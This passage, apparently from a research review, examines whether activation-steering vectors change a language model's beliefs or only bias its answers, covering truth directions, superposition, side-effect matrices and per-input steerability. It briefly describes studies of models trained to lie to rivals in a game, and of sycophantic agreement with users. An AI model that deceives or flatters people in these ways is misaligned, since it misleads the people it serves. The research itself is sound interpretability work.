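Their experiment with token positions is stronger evidence. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only at the label restored the full 100 percent, while adding it only during the reasoning restored nothing. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so a researcher relying on that common control would have accepted the vector. The control tests only whether the vector's direction matters, and direction matters just as much for a vector that points toward a word.

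A test on unrelated trivia would also have missed the bias. Suppose a model asked for the largest planet has log-odds of 15 for "Jupiter" over "contradiction". Adding 3 to the logit of "contradiction" reduces this to 12, and the model still answers "Jupiter" with virtually the same confidence. On an entailment item where "entailment" leads by only 2, the same addition changes the answer to "contradiction". The bias shows up on the rules that the model already handles, which use the same two answers, but not on trivia, where the favored word is never a likely answer. CounterFact's neighbors would reveal a bias toward "Rome", which competes directly with "Paris", but no sentence completion would reveal a bias toward "true".

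On a one-sided test, a bias toward one answer can look like an improvement. Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct got only 45.2 percent of the entailment items right before steering. Its steering vector happened to push it toward answering "entailment", and its accuracy rose to 74.2 percent. Yuan and Vlachos don't treat this as a valid test, because the model hadn't mastered the rules beforehand.

### The disagreement over dose

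Yuan and Vlachos write that doses of 0.5 or less are too weak to fix the contradictions, doses of 1.0 or more override every answer, and no dose in between fixes one without destroying the other. Their figures, which they present as ungated, contradict this.

| Dose, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Accuracy on the full set | Accuracy on CLUTRR, a test about family relations |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69.6% | 50% |
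| 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 (same result at each) | 100% | 100% |
| 1.50 and 2.00 (same result at each) | 68.3% | 50% |

The full set contains both contradictions and entailments, since 69.6 percent is about what a model scores by always answering "entailment". An accuracy of 100 percent should therefore mean that doses from 0.25 to 1.00 fixed every contradiction without harming a single entailment. An appendix also describes perfect recovery at these doses. Perhaps the researchers left the gate on for those rows, or scored only the contradictions. The accuracy of 68.3 percent at 1.50 is also puzzling, because it means that the model still got at least 54 percent of the entailments right, compared with 40.4 percent in the main test at the same dose. The safest reading is that the vector was unselective at 1.50, but it is unclear whether it was also unselective at lower doses.

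A pure answer bias can produce both perfect accuracy at a lower dose and the collapse at a higher one, so perfect accuracy would not show that the vector had repaired any reasoning. Suppose the unsteered log-odds of "contradiction" over "entailment" are −6 on the entailment items and −1 on the contradiction items. The model answers "entailment" every time, although it already separates the two kinds. Adding 3 to both log-odds changes them to −3 and +2, and every answer is right. Adding 7 instead changes them to +1 and +6, and every answer is "contradiction". Distinguishing a bias from a repair would require comparing the vector with a matching constant at each dose, but Yuan and Vlachos report only one strength.

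The example also suggests a test for belief change. A constant bias toward "true" adds the same amount to every statement's log-odds, so it doesn't change how the statements rank by probability. If steering moves "The Louvre is in Rome" above false statements that the model previously rated as more probable, the vector must have done more than add a constant bias.

### A truth vector that favors one answer

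A vector can encode the expected answer even when the researcher labels the data by truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model knows a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it honestly to an ally and falsely to a rival. When the model talks to an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations may have learned either one.

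Conversations with rivals can show whether a probe tracks the truth or the answer the model is expected to give. Jayabahu measured how well each probe ranked these conversations by the true value, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. For a Gemma model trained to lie to rivals every time, the probe trained on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 at the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still readable from the activations, but the probe trained on allies had tracked the expected answer.

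Jayabahu then steered models along the directions from these probes and counted truthful answers to rivals separately for each true value. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The table shows the results of steering it along the direction from the probe trained on allies, at the lowest and highest doses in the range where its answers changed smoothly.

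| True value | Truthful answers, strongest negative dose | Truthful answers, strongest positive dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 68.9% |
| 0 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

This amounts to 84 more truthful answers when the value was 1 and 35 fewer when it was 0. Steering had made the model more likely to answer 1, but total truthfulness also rose by roughly five points over about 1,000 trials, so looking only at the average would make the model seem a little more honest. At high doses in a Gemma model, positive steering made every answer truthful when the value was 1 and none when it was 0, and negative steering did the reverse.

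A preference for a particular token can't explain this result, because the model answered in letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial (e.g. L for 0 and K for 1). But the model might have come to prefer the meaning "1", or to believe more strongly that the value was 1. Either change would make it right more often when the value was 1 and wrong more often when it was 0. Jayabahu therefore concludes that the experiment cannot distinguish an answer bias from a truth feature that the model uses.

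Comparing a model's answers to allies and rivals in the game could distinguish a belief change from a bias toward one answer, but the steering runs covered only rivals. If a model reliably lies to rivals, raising its belief that the value is 1 should make it answer 1 to allies and 0 to rivals, whereas a bias toward 1 should make it answer 1 to both.

The direction that tracked the truth better had less influence on the answers. At a similar dose in an instructed Gemma model, it changed the rate of truthful answers by 12.5 percentage points when the value was 1, while the direction from the probe trained on allies changed it by 45.2 points. A vector's strong control over an answer is therefore poor evidence that it represents the belief behind that answer.

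### Testing both sides of an opinion

Steering against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, raises the same problem with the answers reversed. A vector that makes a model disagree with "the Earth is flat" might also make it disagree with "the Earth is round". *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests both positions on each of 25 topics. The user states one position in one conversation and the opposite position in another, and each time asks the model to answer yes or no.

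Buchan considers whether a steering vector reduces only sycophantic agreement, all agreement equally, or all agreement but by different amounts. The vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement, added at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On seven topics, such as cats versus dogs, the unsteered model agreed with both sides, 93 percent of the time on average. Steering cut that agreement by 89 percent. Agreement with correct facts started at 96 percent and fell by 14 percent. The vector therefore reduced agreement in general, but reduced sycophantic agreement much more.

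Testing only the false side of each fact would have missed this. The unsteered model agreed with those claims less than 6 percent of the time, so agreement had almost no room to fall and the vector would have looked precise. The conversation's tone also mattered. Buchan's original prompt instructed the model to talk like a friend. With a neutral prompt and half the dose, agreement with correct facts fell from 100 to 70 percent, while with the friendly prompt it fell by only 3 percent. A vector can therefore pass in the setting it was built in and fail in another.

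Buchan rules out an equal push toward "no" because the two kinds of agreement started at similar rates and fell by very different amounts, but similar rates can come from very different log-odds. In 20 trials, a model with log-odds of 4 for "yes" and one with log-odds of 9 will both agree nearly every time. Subtracting 5 from each leaves the first agreeing 27 percent of the time and the second 98 percent. The facts may have started much further from the threshold. Measuring the log-odds of "yes" directly, instead of counting answers, would show whether the push was equal. A random direction, tested on some of the items, produced a gap of only 7 points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 75 for the real vector. That rules out generic damage as the explanation, but not an equal push.

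Steering can avoid this failure. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes separate difference-of-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery. In three models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, steering along each direction changed the matching behavior and had little effect on the other two. Buchan's vector came from all kinds of agreement together. The choice of which examples to contrast may therefore matter more than whether the method uses simple averages or something more elaborate.

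### Controls that share the target's answer

Based on these cases, an experimenter can run a set of control items alongside the target. For a vector meant to make the model believe the Louvre is in Rome, with "true" and "false" as the answers, the control items could look like this.

| Control statement | "True" if the belief changed | "True" if the vector only favors that word |
|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in Paris. | Less likely | More likely |
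| The Louvre is not in Rome. | Less likely | More likely |
| The Sydney Opera House is in Cairo. | No change | More likely |
| A claim the model finds about as likely as not, unrelated to the Louvre | No change | More likely |

**False claims with the same answer.** These claims must be false whatever the model believes about the target, a condition the passports did not meet. They also need suitable starting points, as research on introspection illustrates. Researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. Since the vector could simply bias the model toward "yes", *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The same vectors did not make Claude Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to these questions more often. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*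 (2026) repeats this control on a larger scale, with 20 questions and 15,000 steered trials for each of two models. Steering produced no general bias toward "yes" and if anything favored "no".

Such controls can still miss a bias toward one answer if the model is too certain of its answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer. The shift reached 8 points on ambiguous questions and 25.8 points on confusing ones, which the model often got wrong. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.01 percent by only 0.06 points, but a probability of 50 percent by 38 points. An experimenter should therefore include claims the model is unsure about and compare log-odds on all the claims.

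**Reversed wording.** The first row of the table allows a rough separation of the two effects. If ΔL(Rome) and ΔL(Paris) are the changes in the log-odds of "true" for the two locations of the Louvre, then

belief part = ½[ΔL(Rome) − ΔL(Paris)]

bias part = ½[ΔL(Rome) + ΔL(Paris)]

If the two changes are +5.0 and −3.0, the belief part is 4.0 and the bias part is 1.0. If they are +5.0 and +4.6, the belief part is only 0.2 and the bias part is 4.8. This assumes that a change in belief moves both statements equally far in opposite directions, which may not be quite true. The average shift on unrelated false claims gives a second estimate of the bias, which should roughly agree with the first. Negated statements are also useful if the unsteered model handles the word "not" correctly. For ratings, the equivalent is to reverse the scale, so that 0 means "very much" and 10 means "not at all".

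Half of the test items should have "true" as the right answer and half "false", with separate results for each half. Random answer codes like Jayabahu's help to remove preferences for a particular token, though not for a particular meaning. Balance is just as important in the data used to produce the vector. If "yes" always accompanies a claim of consciousness, the vector will contain some of the claim and some of a general "yes". Adding questions such as "Do you lack consciousness?" would pair "yes" with denials too, so its effect would average out. A vector can also contain both a bias and a real effect. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a vector trained to improve models' introspective reports contained a general "YES" component in the middle layers, though its effect seemed mainly to be more assertive reporting.

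For a logit-bias baseline, the experimenter leaves the activations unchanged and adds a constant β to the logit of "true", chosen to shift the target's log-odds as far as steering did. The experimenter then applies the same β to every other item. If the steering vector and the constant shift all the items alike, including the reversed ones, the results are not evidence of a changed belief. The comparison has to cover each dose and each answer format, because a general tendency to affirm could favor "true" in one test, "yes" in another and high ratings in a third.

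Some resemblance to the constant is normal. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering works best for concepts whose vector, multiplied directly by the model's output weights, already favors the target word, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 across five models. For open models, Yuan and Vlachos recommend comparing the vector with the output weights for the two labels, but they leave that measurement to later work. A close match would be a warning sign, but a poor match would not rule out a bias, because later layers can still turn what the vector adds into a push toward one word.

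## How a change spreads through shared representations

A vector with no answer bias can still change beliefs that the researcher meant to leave alone, because models reuse the same internal directions for many propositions. A direction found with statements about the Louvre may encode truth in general, a whole domain of facts, or one feature that overlaps with many others. Steering along it would change a different set of beliefs in each case.

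### A direction for truth in general

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones on any topic. To find where LLaMA-2-13B represents a statement's truth value, they first gave it a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. Replacing activations at the city's name or the end of the prompt changed the model's verdict, as one would expect, but so did replacing them at the last word of the statement or the full stop after it. Information about the whole statement seems to collect there.

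They then computed a difference-of-means vector from statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and their negations. They added it at the end of statements on a different subject, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and asked the model to label each one TRUE or FALSE. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the normalized effect on false statements is

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

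An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. Adding the vector to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true ones had an effect of 0.97. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own software and got 0.88 and 0.98, so the result is reliable for this model and these statements.

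The vector came from statements about cities but also changed the model's judgments about Spanish vocabulary, so it isn't specific to any one proposition. The researcher can target a statement only by choosing where to add the vector. Adding it at the full stop of "The Louvre is in Rome." should make the model call that statement true, and the same should hold for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." To imitate a change of belief, the researcher would have to add the vector to some sentences and subtract it from others, and would need to know in advance which sentences follow from the target belief.

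Marks and Tegmark measured only whether the model judged a statement true or false, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model would reason from a statement it had been steered to accept. One could test this by giving the model the sentence "The Louvre is in Rome." and then asking in which country visitors can see the Mona Lisa, with and without the steering vector applied at the sentence's full stop.

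The direction may also encode something that usually goes with truth, rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark made another vector from nonfactual text by contrasting likely next words with unlikely ones. Its effects were 0.70 and 0.54, which surprised them because it did poorly as a truth classifier. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 among the translation statements, so a push toward "plausible" would look much like a push toward "true". Jayabahu found that a push along a truth direction can also favor one answer on every trial.

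Negated statements can help distinguish a direction that tracks truth from one that tracks something correlated with it. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction to affirmative statements in a small Qwen model. It ranked new affirmative statements almost perfectly, with a score of 0.981 where 0.5 is chance, but it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, at 0.079. A direction computed from both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The affirmative direction may track what Marks and Tegmark call "close association" between two things. Such a direction would rank both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" highly, even though the second is false.

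If so, the narrower direction might behave more like a belief. Strengthening the association between the Louvre and Rome should make "The Louvre is in Rome" more probable and "The Louvre is not in Rome" less probable, as a real change of belief would, whereas a vector for truth in general would raise the probability of both. Vicidomini's scores come from reading activations rather than steering them, so this prediction still needs testing.

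*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model would have a general truth direction. The paper describes a one-layer transformer trained on text in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a line, because the reliability of a text so far helps predict what comes next. If large models acquire the direction for the same reason, adding it at one full stop could also change the model's predictions for the sentences that follow, which is another reason to test neighbors placed after the steered statement.

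### General and domain-specific directions

Researchers have disagreed about how general these directions are, since some truth probes work on new topics and others fail. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model has both kinds of direction, and many in between. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added cases of sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. To separate the general directions from the specific ones, they used a procedure called Stratified INLP:

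1. Train a linear probe on all the domains together and record its direction.
2. Delete that direction from every activation, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. This yields several perpendicular directions that work across domains.
3. With those directions deleted, train probes on one domain at a time.

The probes from the last step remained accurate in their own domain but fell to near chance in the others. In a fuller version, the researchers also removed directions shared by only some of the domains before looking for directions specific to one.

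They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along both kinds of direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, multiplying the odds of the right answer by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. They were larger on questions where the model was already confident.

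Ying and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the questions tested factual knowledge, while the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The other is that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and the model may never use this blend even though a probe can read it.

The second explanation seems to conflict with the large effects that Marks and Tegmark got from a direction that worked across topics, but the two experiments steered at different moments. Marks and Tegmark added their vector at the end of a finished statement, which the model was about to judge. Ying and colleagues changed a constant term in one layer, which affects every position, while the model was still retrieving an answer and had no statement to judge. A general truth direction may control how a model judges statements without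 much affecting what it recalls.

A truth direction can be separate enough from the direction for a related behavior that steering along it has little effect on that behavior. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering Gemma-3 along a truthfulness direction made its answers more accurate, but the model dropped correct answers under pressure from the user about as often as before. Steering along a sycophancy direction made the model drop far fewer correct answers, with little change in accuracy.

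Even a domain-specific direction covers many propositions. A direction for empirical truth applies to claims about the Louvre, the Eiffel Tower and the boiling point of water. Steering along it might not affect fiction or logic, so a researcher who used only arithmetic as the unrelated control could wrongly conclude that the vector changed only the target belief. The unrelated control facts should come from several domains, including the target's own.

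### Context can rotate the direction

A truth vector fitted to statements without context may point in the wrong direction in a conversation. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth vectors with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they instructed the model once to support it and once to refute it, then subtracted the activations for the false completion from those for the true one. In the early layers, the vectors with and without context were almost perpendicular. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in the two larger models, but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted the model's existing knowledge rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it.

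If the original vector is at an angle θ to the new direction, its component along that direction is cos θ times its length. At 60 degrees, that component is 0.5 of the vector's length, and the perpendicular component is 0.87. A researcher who doubled the steering strength to make up for the loss would also double the perpendicular component. The problem would be worst in tests that put "The Louvre is in Rome" before a neighbor prompt, because that sentence contradicts what the model learned in training.

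However, the vectors that rotate may not represent truth. The true completion supports a true statement and refutes a false one. Each statement's truth vector is therefore the difference between supporting and refuting, with a plus or minus sign that depends on whether the statement is true. The sign is the same with and without context, so it doesn't affect the angle, and the researchers would have measured the same rotation even if every truth label had been wrong. They may instead have measured how context changes the representation of "support this claim". Adarsh and colleagues found that steering along these vectors flips the model's output, but that would happen under both interpretations. Either way, a vector's specificity in one kind of prompt is poor evidence of its specificity in another.

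### More features than dimensions

Directions that encode different features can interfere with one another. In a space of three dimensions, only three directions can be mutually perpendicular, so if a network represents six features there, some of them must overlap. This is called superposition. Language models have thousands of dimensions but probably far more features.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, work out what this does to an intervention. Let each feature k have a direction f_k of length 1, and suppose that the model reads the feature's strength by projecting the activation onto f_k. Adding δ units of feature j then changes the reading of feature k by

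δ ⟨f_j, f_k⟩

where ⟨f_j, f_k⟩ is the overlap between the two directions, or the cosine of the angle between them. In their bound on the resulting error, the part due to the intervention grows with

δ² × (sum of ⟨f_j, f_k⟩² over all other features k)

Doubling the dose therefore quadruples this term.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. The sparse autoencoder in their experiment had 65,536 features, and the activations of its model, Gemma 2 2B, have 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound implies that the squared overlaps between an average feature and all the others must add up to at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27. If that total were spread evenly, each overlap would be about 0.02, and moving one feature by 10 units would change the reading of every other feature by about 0.2, up or down. Shifts of that size might have little effect on later layers, but the same total could also fall mostly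 on a few features closely related to the target, where it would have a larger effect.

Miller and colleagues trained the autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features and then fine-tuned the language model around it. In one word problem about writing letters, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624. A stronger penalty isolated swaps like this one better without reducing accuracy on ordinary math problems. This supports the theory, but the method required changing the model, so steering an existing model as it is still means working with its overlapping features.

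Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured overlaps between individual facts, although for weight editing. Each subject has a key, the pattern that triggers a ROME edit of it. For keys k_i and k_j, the share of an edit to the first subject that reaches the second is

p(k_i, k_j) = (k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_j) / (k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_i)

where C describes how the keys vary in general. A value of 0 means no interference, and 1 means that the second subject receives the whole change. The researchers computed p for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects in eleven models. Most values were close to zero, and larger models tended to have less overlap, but a few pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of four models, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had values above 0.95. Giving the poet Mayakovsky French as his native language in that layer would do the same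 to the dissident Bukovsky.

Hu and colleagues think such pairs overlap because the facts are closely related, but the spelling may matter more. Editing methods usually take the key from the last token of the subject's name, and in the first layer that activation still depends mostly on the token itself. Both surnames end in "ovsky". Another pair with very high values, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", are products of rival companies, but their names end in the same digit. A neighborhood test should therefore include subjects whose names look like the target's, as well as subjects similar in meaning. Because strong overlaps are rare, a test with ten randomly chosen neighbors could easily miss all of them.

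A constant steering vector has no key, so it behaves as if p were 1 for every prompt that receives it.

### Sadness, anger and other neighbors

Steering one concept can also change others that the model has learned to associate with it. In *Stories in Space*, Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated each on a scale from 0 to 10 for six emotions after every sentence. Steering toward sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The researchers mapped the emotions using the model's unsteered ratings, and the closer two emotions were on the map, the more steering one tended to change the ratings for the other, with a correlation of 0.65. For six genres, the correlation was 0.42. The map put happiness and surprise in one group and the four other emotions in another, and steering toward an emotion had almost no average effect on the other group. When the researchers steered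 a set of arbitrary concepts with no shared structure, the effects were weaker on the target concept and stronger on the other concepts.

Some of this spread may be reasonable. A reader who learns that a story is sadder than it seemed should probably lower their estimate of how happy it is, and may also expect more anger. Only the change in anger beyond what the extra sadness justifies should count as an off-target shift. One could estimate the justified change by comparing sadder and less sad stories without steering.

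Training a model toward one belief can strengthen a related belief in much the same way. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training ten models separately toward each of six beliefs about oneself, such as being worthless or unlovable. The training texts contained only immediate reactions to everyday situations and hardly ever named the belief. On a later questionnaire, the trained belief gained the most in five of the six cases. Training toward "unlovable" raised that belief by 9.5 percentage points, which would have counted as a success if only the target had been checked, but it raised "worthless" by 13.7.

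### A cross-effect matrix for 67 behaviors

If a change spreads according to the geometry of a model's representations, researchers might be able to predict where it will spread without testing every pair of beliefs or behaviors. The largest attempt so far is *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which measured how steering each of 67 behaviors changes all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviors include concision, initiative, refusal and the disclosure of uncertainty.

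For each behavior, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector and found the widest range of doses at which the model still wrote normal text. They steered at five doses across that range, using 96 prompts from six settings, such as coding and emotional support. They sampled four responses per prompt at each dose, for a total of about 128,000 texts per model. Another language model scored every text from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. For each pair of steered and measured behaviors, the researchers fitted a line to score against dose for each prompt, then averaged the slopes across prompts. They put these averages in a matrix with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured behavior. They kept only the rows where the vector reliably changed the behavior it was meant to change, and tested every entry for significance, correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

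| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors that steering reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 | 1,676 | 1,562 |
| As a share of all pairs | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average per steered behavior | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Pairs significant both ways but with opposite signs | 39 | 95 | 53 |

The typical significant side effect moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of doses, so the effect would be smaller at an ordinary dose. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Blind human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 behaviors, so the judge's agreement with people is less certain.

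A single pattern, ranging from elaborate to terse, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in each matrix, so steering toward initiative also brings longer explanations and less concision. Many of the side effects thus reflect this one pattern. However, about half of the significant ones stayed largely unchanged when the researchers removed it, so it doesn't explain all of them.

The cosine similarity between two steering vectors, the usual shortcut for predicting side effects, predicts them poorly. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variance in the side effects, and its best variant explained 23 percent. The vectors' similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, did not correlate positively with their effect on refusal.

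Cosine similarity fails to predict side effects partly because it is symmetric. It gives one value for A and B, but steering A often affects B differently than steering B affects A. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite signs, which no symmetric measure can predict correctly. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

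### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

The researchers did better by treating the steered and the measured behavior differently. They recorded activations from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered texts per model and learned two things from them. One was a matrix W that predicts the activation a few layers later from the activation at the steering layer. The other was a probe r_j for each behavior j, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation. For a vector v_i, the forecast is

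predicted effect of i on j = ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩

W maps the vector to its effect later in the model, and the probe measures how much of that effect looks like behavior j. Exchanging i and j gives a different number, so the forecast can represent cases where steering i changes j more than steering j changes i.

The method got the sign right for 68 to 78 percent of the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Its predictions are useful for deciding what to check, but roughly a quarter of the flagged effects go in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The probes seem to be the weak part, because replacing the predicted change in activations with the real one improved the forecasts only modestly.

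The size of an effect depended mostly on the behavior being measured, since some behaviors move easily whichever vector one adds. Ranking behaviors by how much they usually move under steering identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found something similar with a different intervention. Their main model sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and they forced tokens through the experts that a chosen concept's words use most. They did this for each of nine concepts and measured the effect on the words of all nine. Promoting religion raised the log-odds of religious words by 2.59, more than it raised those of any other concept's words. But promoting nature lowered the log-odds of nature words by 0.40 and raised those of religious words by 1.67. Promoting law raised the log-odds of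 religious words slightly more than those of legal words. The overlap between two concepts' experts did not predict this leakage. Religious words seem easy to shift in this model, as some behaviors are in the larger study.

A large shift in a neighboring belief may be due more to how easily that belief moves than to the particular steering vector. Steering the model with several unrelated vectors of the same length would show how easily each neighboring belief moves in general.

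### What is missing for single facts

The 67-behavior study measured styles and habits, which are much broader than a belief about where a museum is. No one appears to have built an equivalent matrix for steering single facts. The nearest substitutes come from weight editing. Hase and colleagues recorded which answers changed when they flipped single claims in a small model, and Hu's table lists overlapping keys but no changed answers.

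Other work on weight edits suggests that geometry predicts part of the damage. Huang and colleagues applied five editing methods to GPT-J, and on average 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same changed from right to wrong. This happened more often when a fact's key was close to the edit's, and most clearly when the facts to be preserved were densely packed. Closeness helped facts that should have changed, but only up to a point, after which it could hurt because neighbors with different new answers interfered with each other. The researchers treat these patterns as correlations, since they did not vary the geometry themselves. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes a related measure called GradSim, which is the cosine between the gradients for two facts. Each gradient is taken of the answer's probability with respect to the model's weights,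 and shows how the weights would have to change to make that answer more likely.

GradSim is also symmetric, which is a serious limitation for beliefs because entailment runs in one direction. A model that comes to believe the Louvre is in Rome should conclude that it is in Italy. But a model that comes to believe it is in Italy should become only somewhat more inclined to believe it is in Rome, since it could also be in Milan or Florence. If a symmetric measure predicted every change perfectly, that would be evidence that the vector's effect was spreading through resemblance rather than through inference.

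An asymmetric forecast for facts is easy to write down. Let L_j be the log-odds for neighbor prompt j, and g_j the gradient of L_j with respect to the activation where the vector goes in. For small doses,

ΔL_j ≈ α ⟨v, g_j⟩

Once a researcher has computed g_j for a prompt, they can reuse it for every candidate vector at that layer and position. They could screen thousands of facts this way and add the ones predicted to change most to the neighborhood test, since ten neighbors chosen by hand might not include them. The approximation will fail at larger steering strengths, so the researcher still has to test the selected facts by running the model with the vector added.

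## Why some inputs respond and others do not

A steering vector can be unreliable even on the belief it is meant to change. It may change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome" on one prompt about the Louvre, have no effect on another, and make "Paris" more likely on a third. Averaging over many prompts hides these differences, which affect how to interpret any off-target test.

### Measuring one input at a time

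The steerability of a single input is the slope of its answer margin against dose. The margin is L, the log-odds of the intended answer over its rival. The researcher measures L at several doses α_k, fits a straight line by least squares, and takes its slope:

s = Σ (α_k − ᾱ)(L(α_k) − L̄) / Σ (α_k − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ and L̄ are the averages of the doses and margins. A slope of 2 means that each unit of dose adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because steering moves it the wrong way. The anti-steerable fraction is the share of inputs with negative slopes.

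The table lists six ways of asking a model where the Louvre is. If the log-odds follow a straight line, as assumed here, the slope equals the shift at a dose of 1.

| Wording (invented numbers) | L at dose 0 | L at dose 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in… | −3.8 | +1.1 | +4.9 |
| The city where tourists visit the Louvre is… | −3.0 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| The Musée du Louvre stands in… | −4.4 | −0.2 | +4.2 |
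| To see the Louvre, take a train to… | −2.5 | +0.9 | +3.4 |
| Which city is home to the Louvre? | −4.1 | −4.9 | −0.8 |
| The Louvre's postal address is in… | −5.0 | −6.2 | −1.2 |

Two of the six wordings moved toward Paris, even though the average slope is 2.5, enough to multiply the odds of Rome by 12. Reporting only the average would make the steering look successful. A higher dose can help an input that responds weakly, but it makes a reversed response worse. Doubling the dose would double the average shift toward Rome and also push those two wordings twice as far toward Paris.

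### Forty datasets, two models

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and were the first to study how much it varies between inputs. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the questions ask whether the model would say something that fits a certain belief or trait, such as the belief that humans aren't watching it. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5.

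In every dataset, the slopes covered a wide range that included negative values. They clustered around a single value where steering worked well, for example on questions about accepting a new, neutral goal, but often formed two clusters where it worked badly, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

An anti-steerable fraction near one half is ambiguous, because a vector with no systematic effect would also move about half of the inputs the wrong way, most of them only slightly. Two well-separated clusters of slopes are harder to explain by such a vector, so the fraction is much more informative next to a plot of the slopes.

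Part of the variation came from the answer format. Each question has options A and B, which in many datasets are "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues randomized which option expressed the behavior so that the vector would not just encode "A" or "Yes", but the slopes still depended on the format. Inputs were generally easier to steer when the intended answer was "Yes", and whether A or B was easier varied by dataset. These two factors explained much of the variance between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

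A push toward one answer could produce both the two clusters and the reversals. Suppose that each unit of dose adds s toward the behavior and b toward the word "Yes". Then

slope = s + b if the intended answer is "Yes"
slope = s − b if the intended answer is "No"

With s = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the slopes are 2.0 and −1.0. Half of a balanced dataset is then anti-steerable, even though the average slope is positive, at 0.5.

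The bias survived even though balanced training data should have averaged it out of the vector. The cancellation may have been incomplete, or later layers may convert the same vector into a stronger push toward one of the answers. Tan and colleagues leave the question open. Since balancing the training examples does not guarantee an unbiased vector, the slopes still have to be computed separately for each answer and position.

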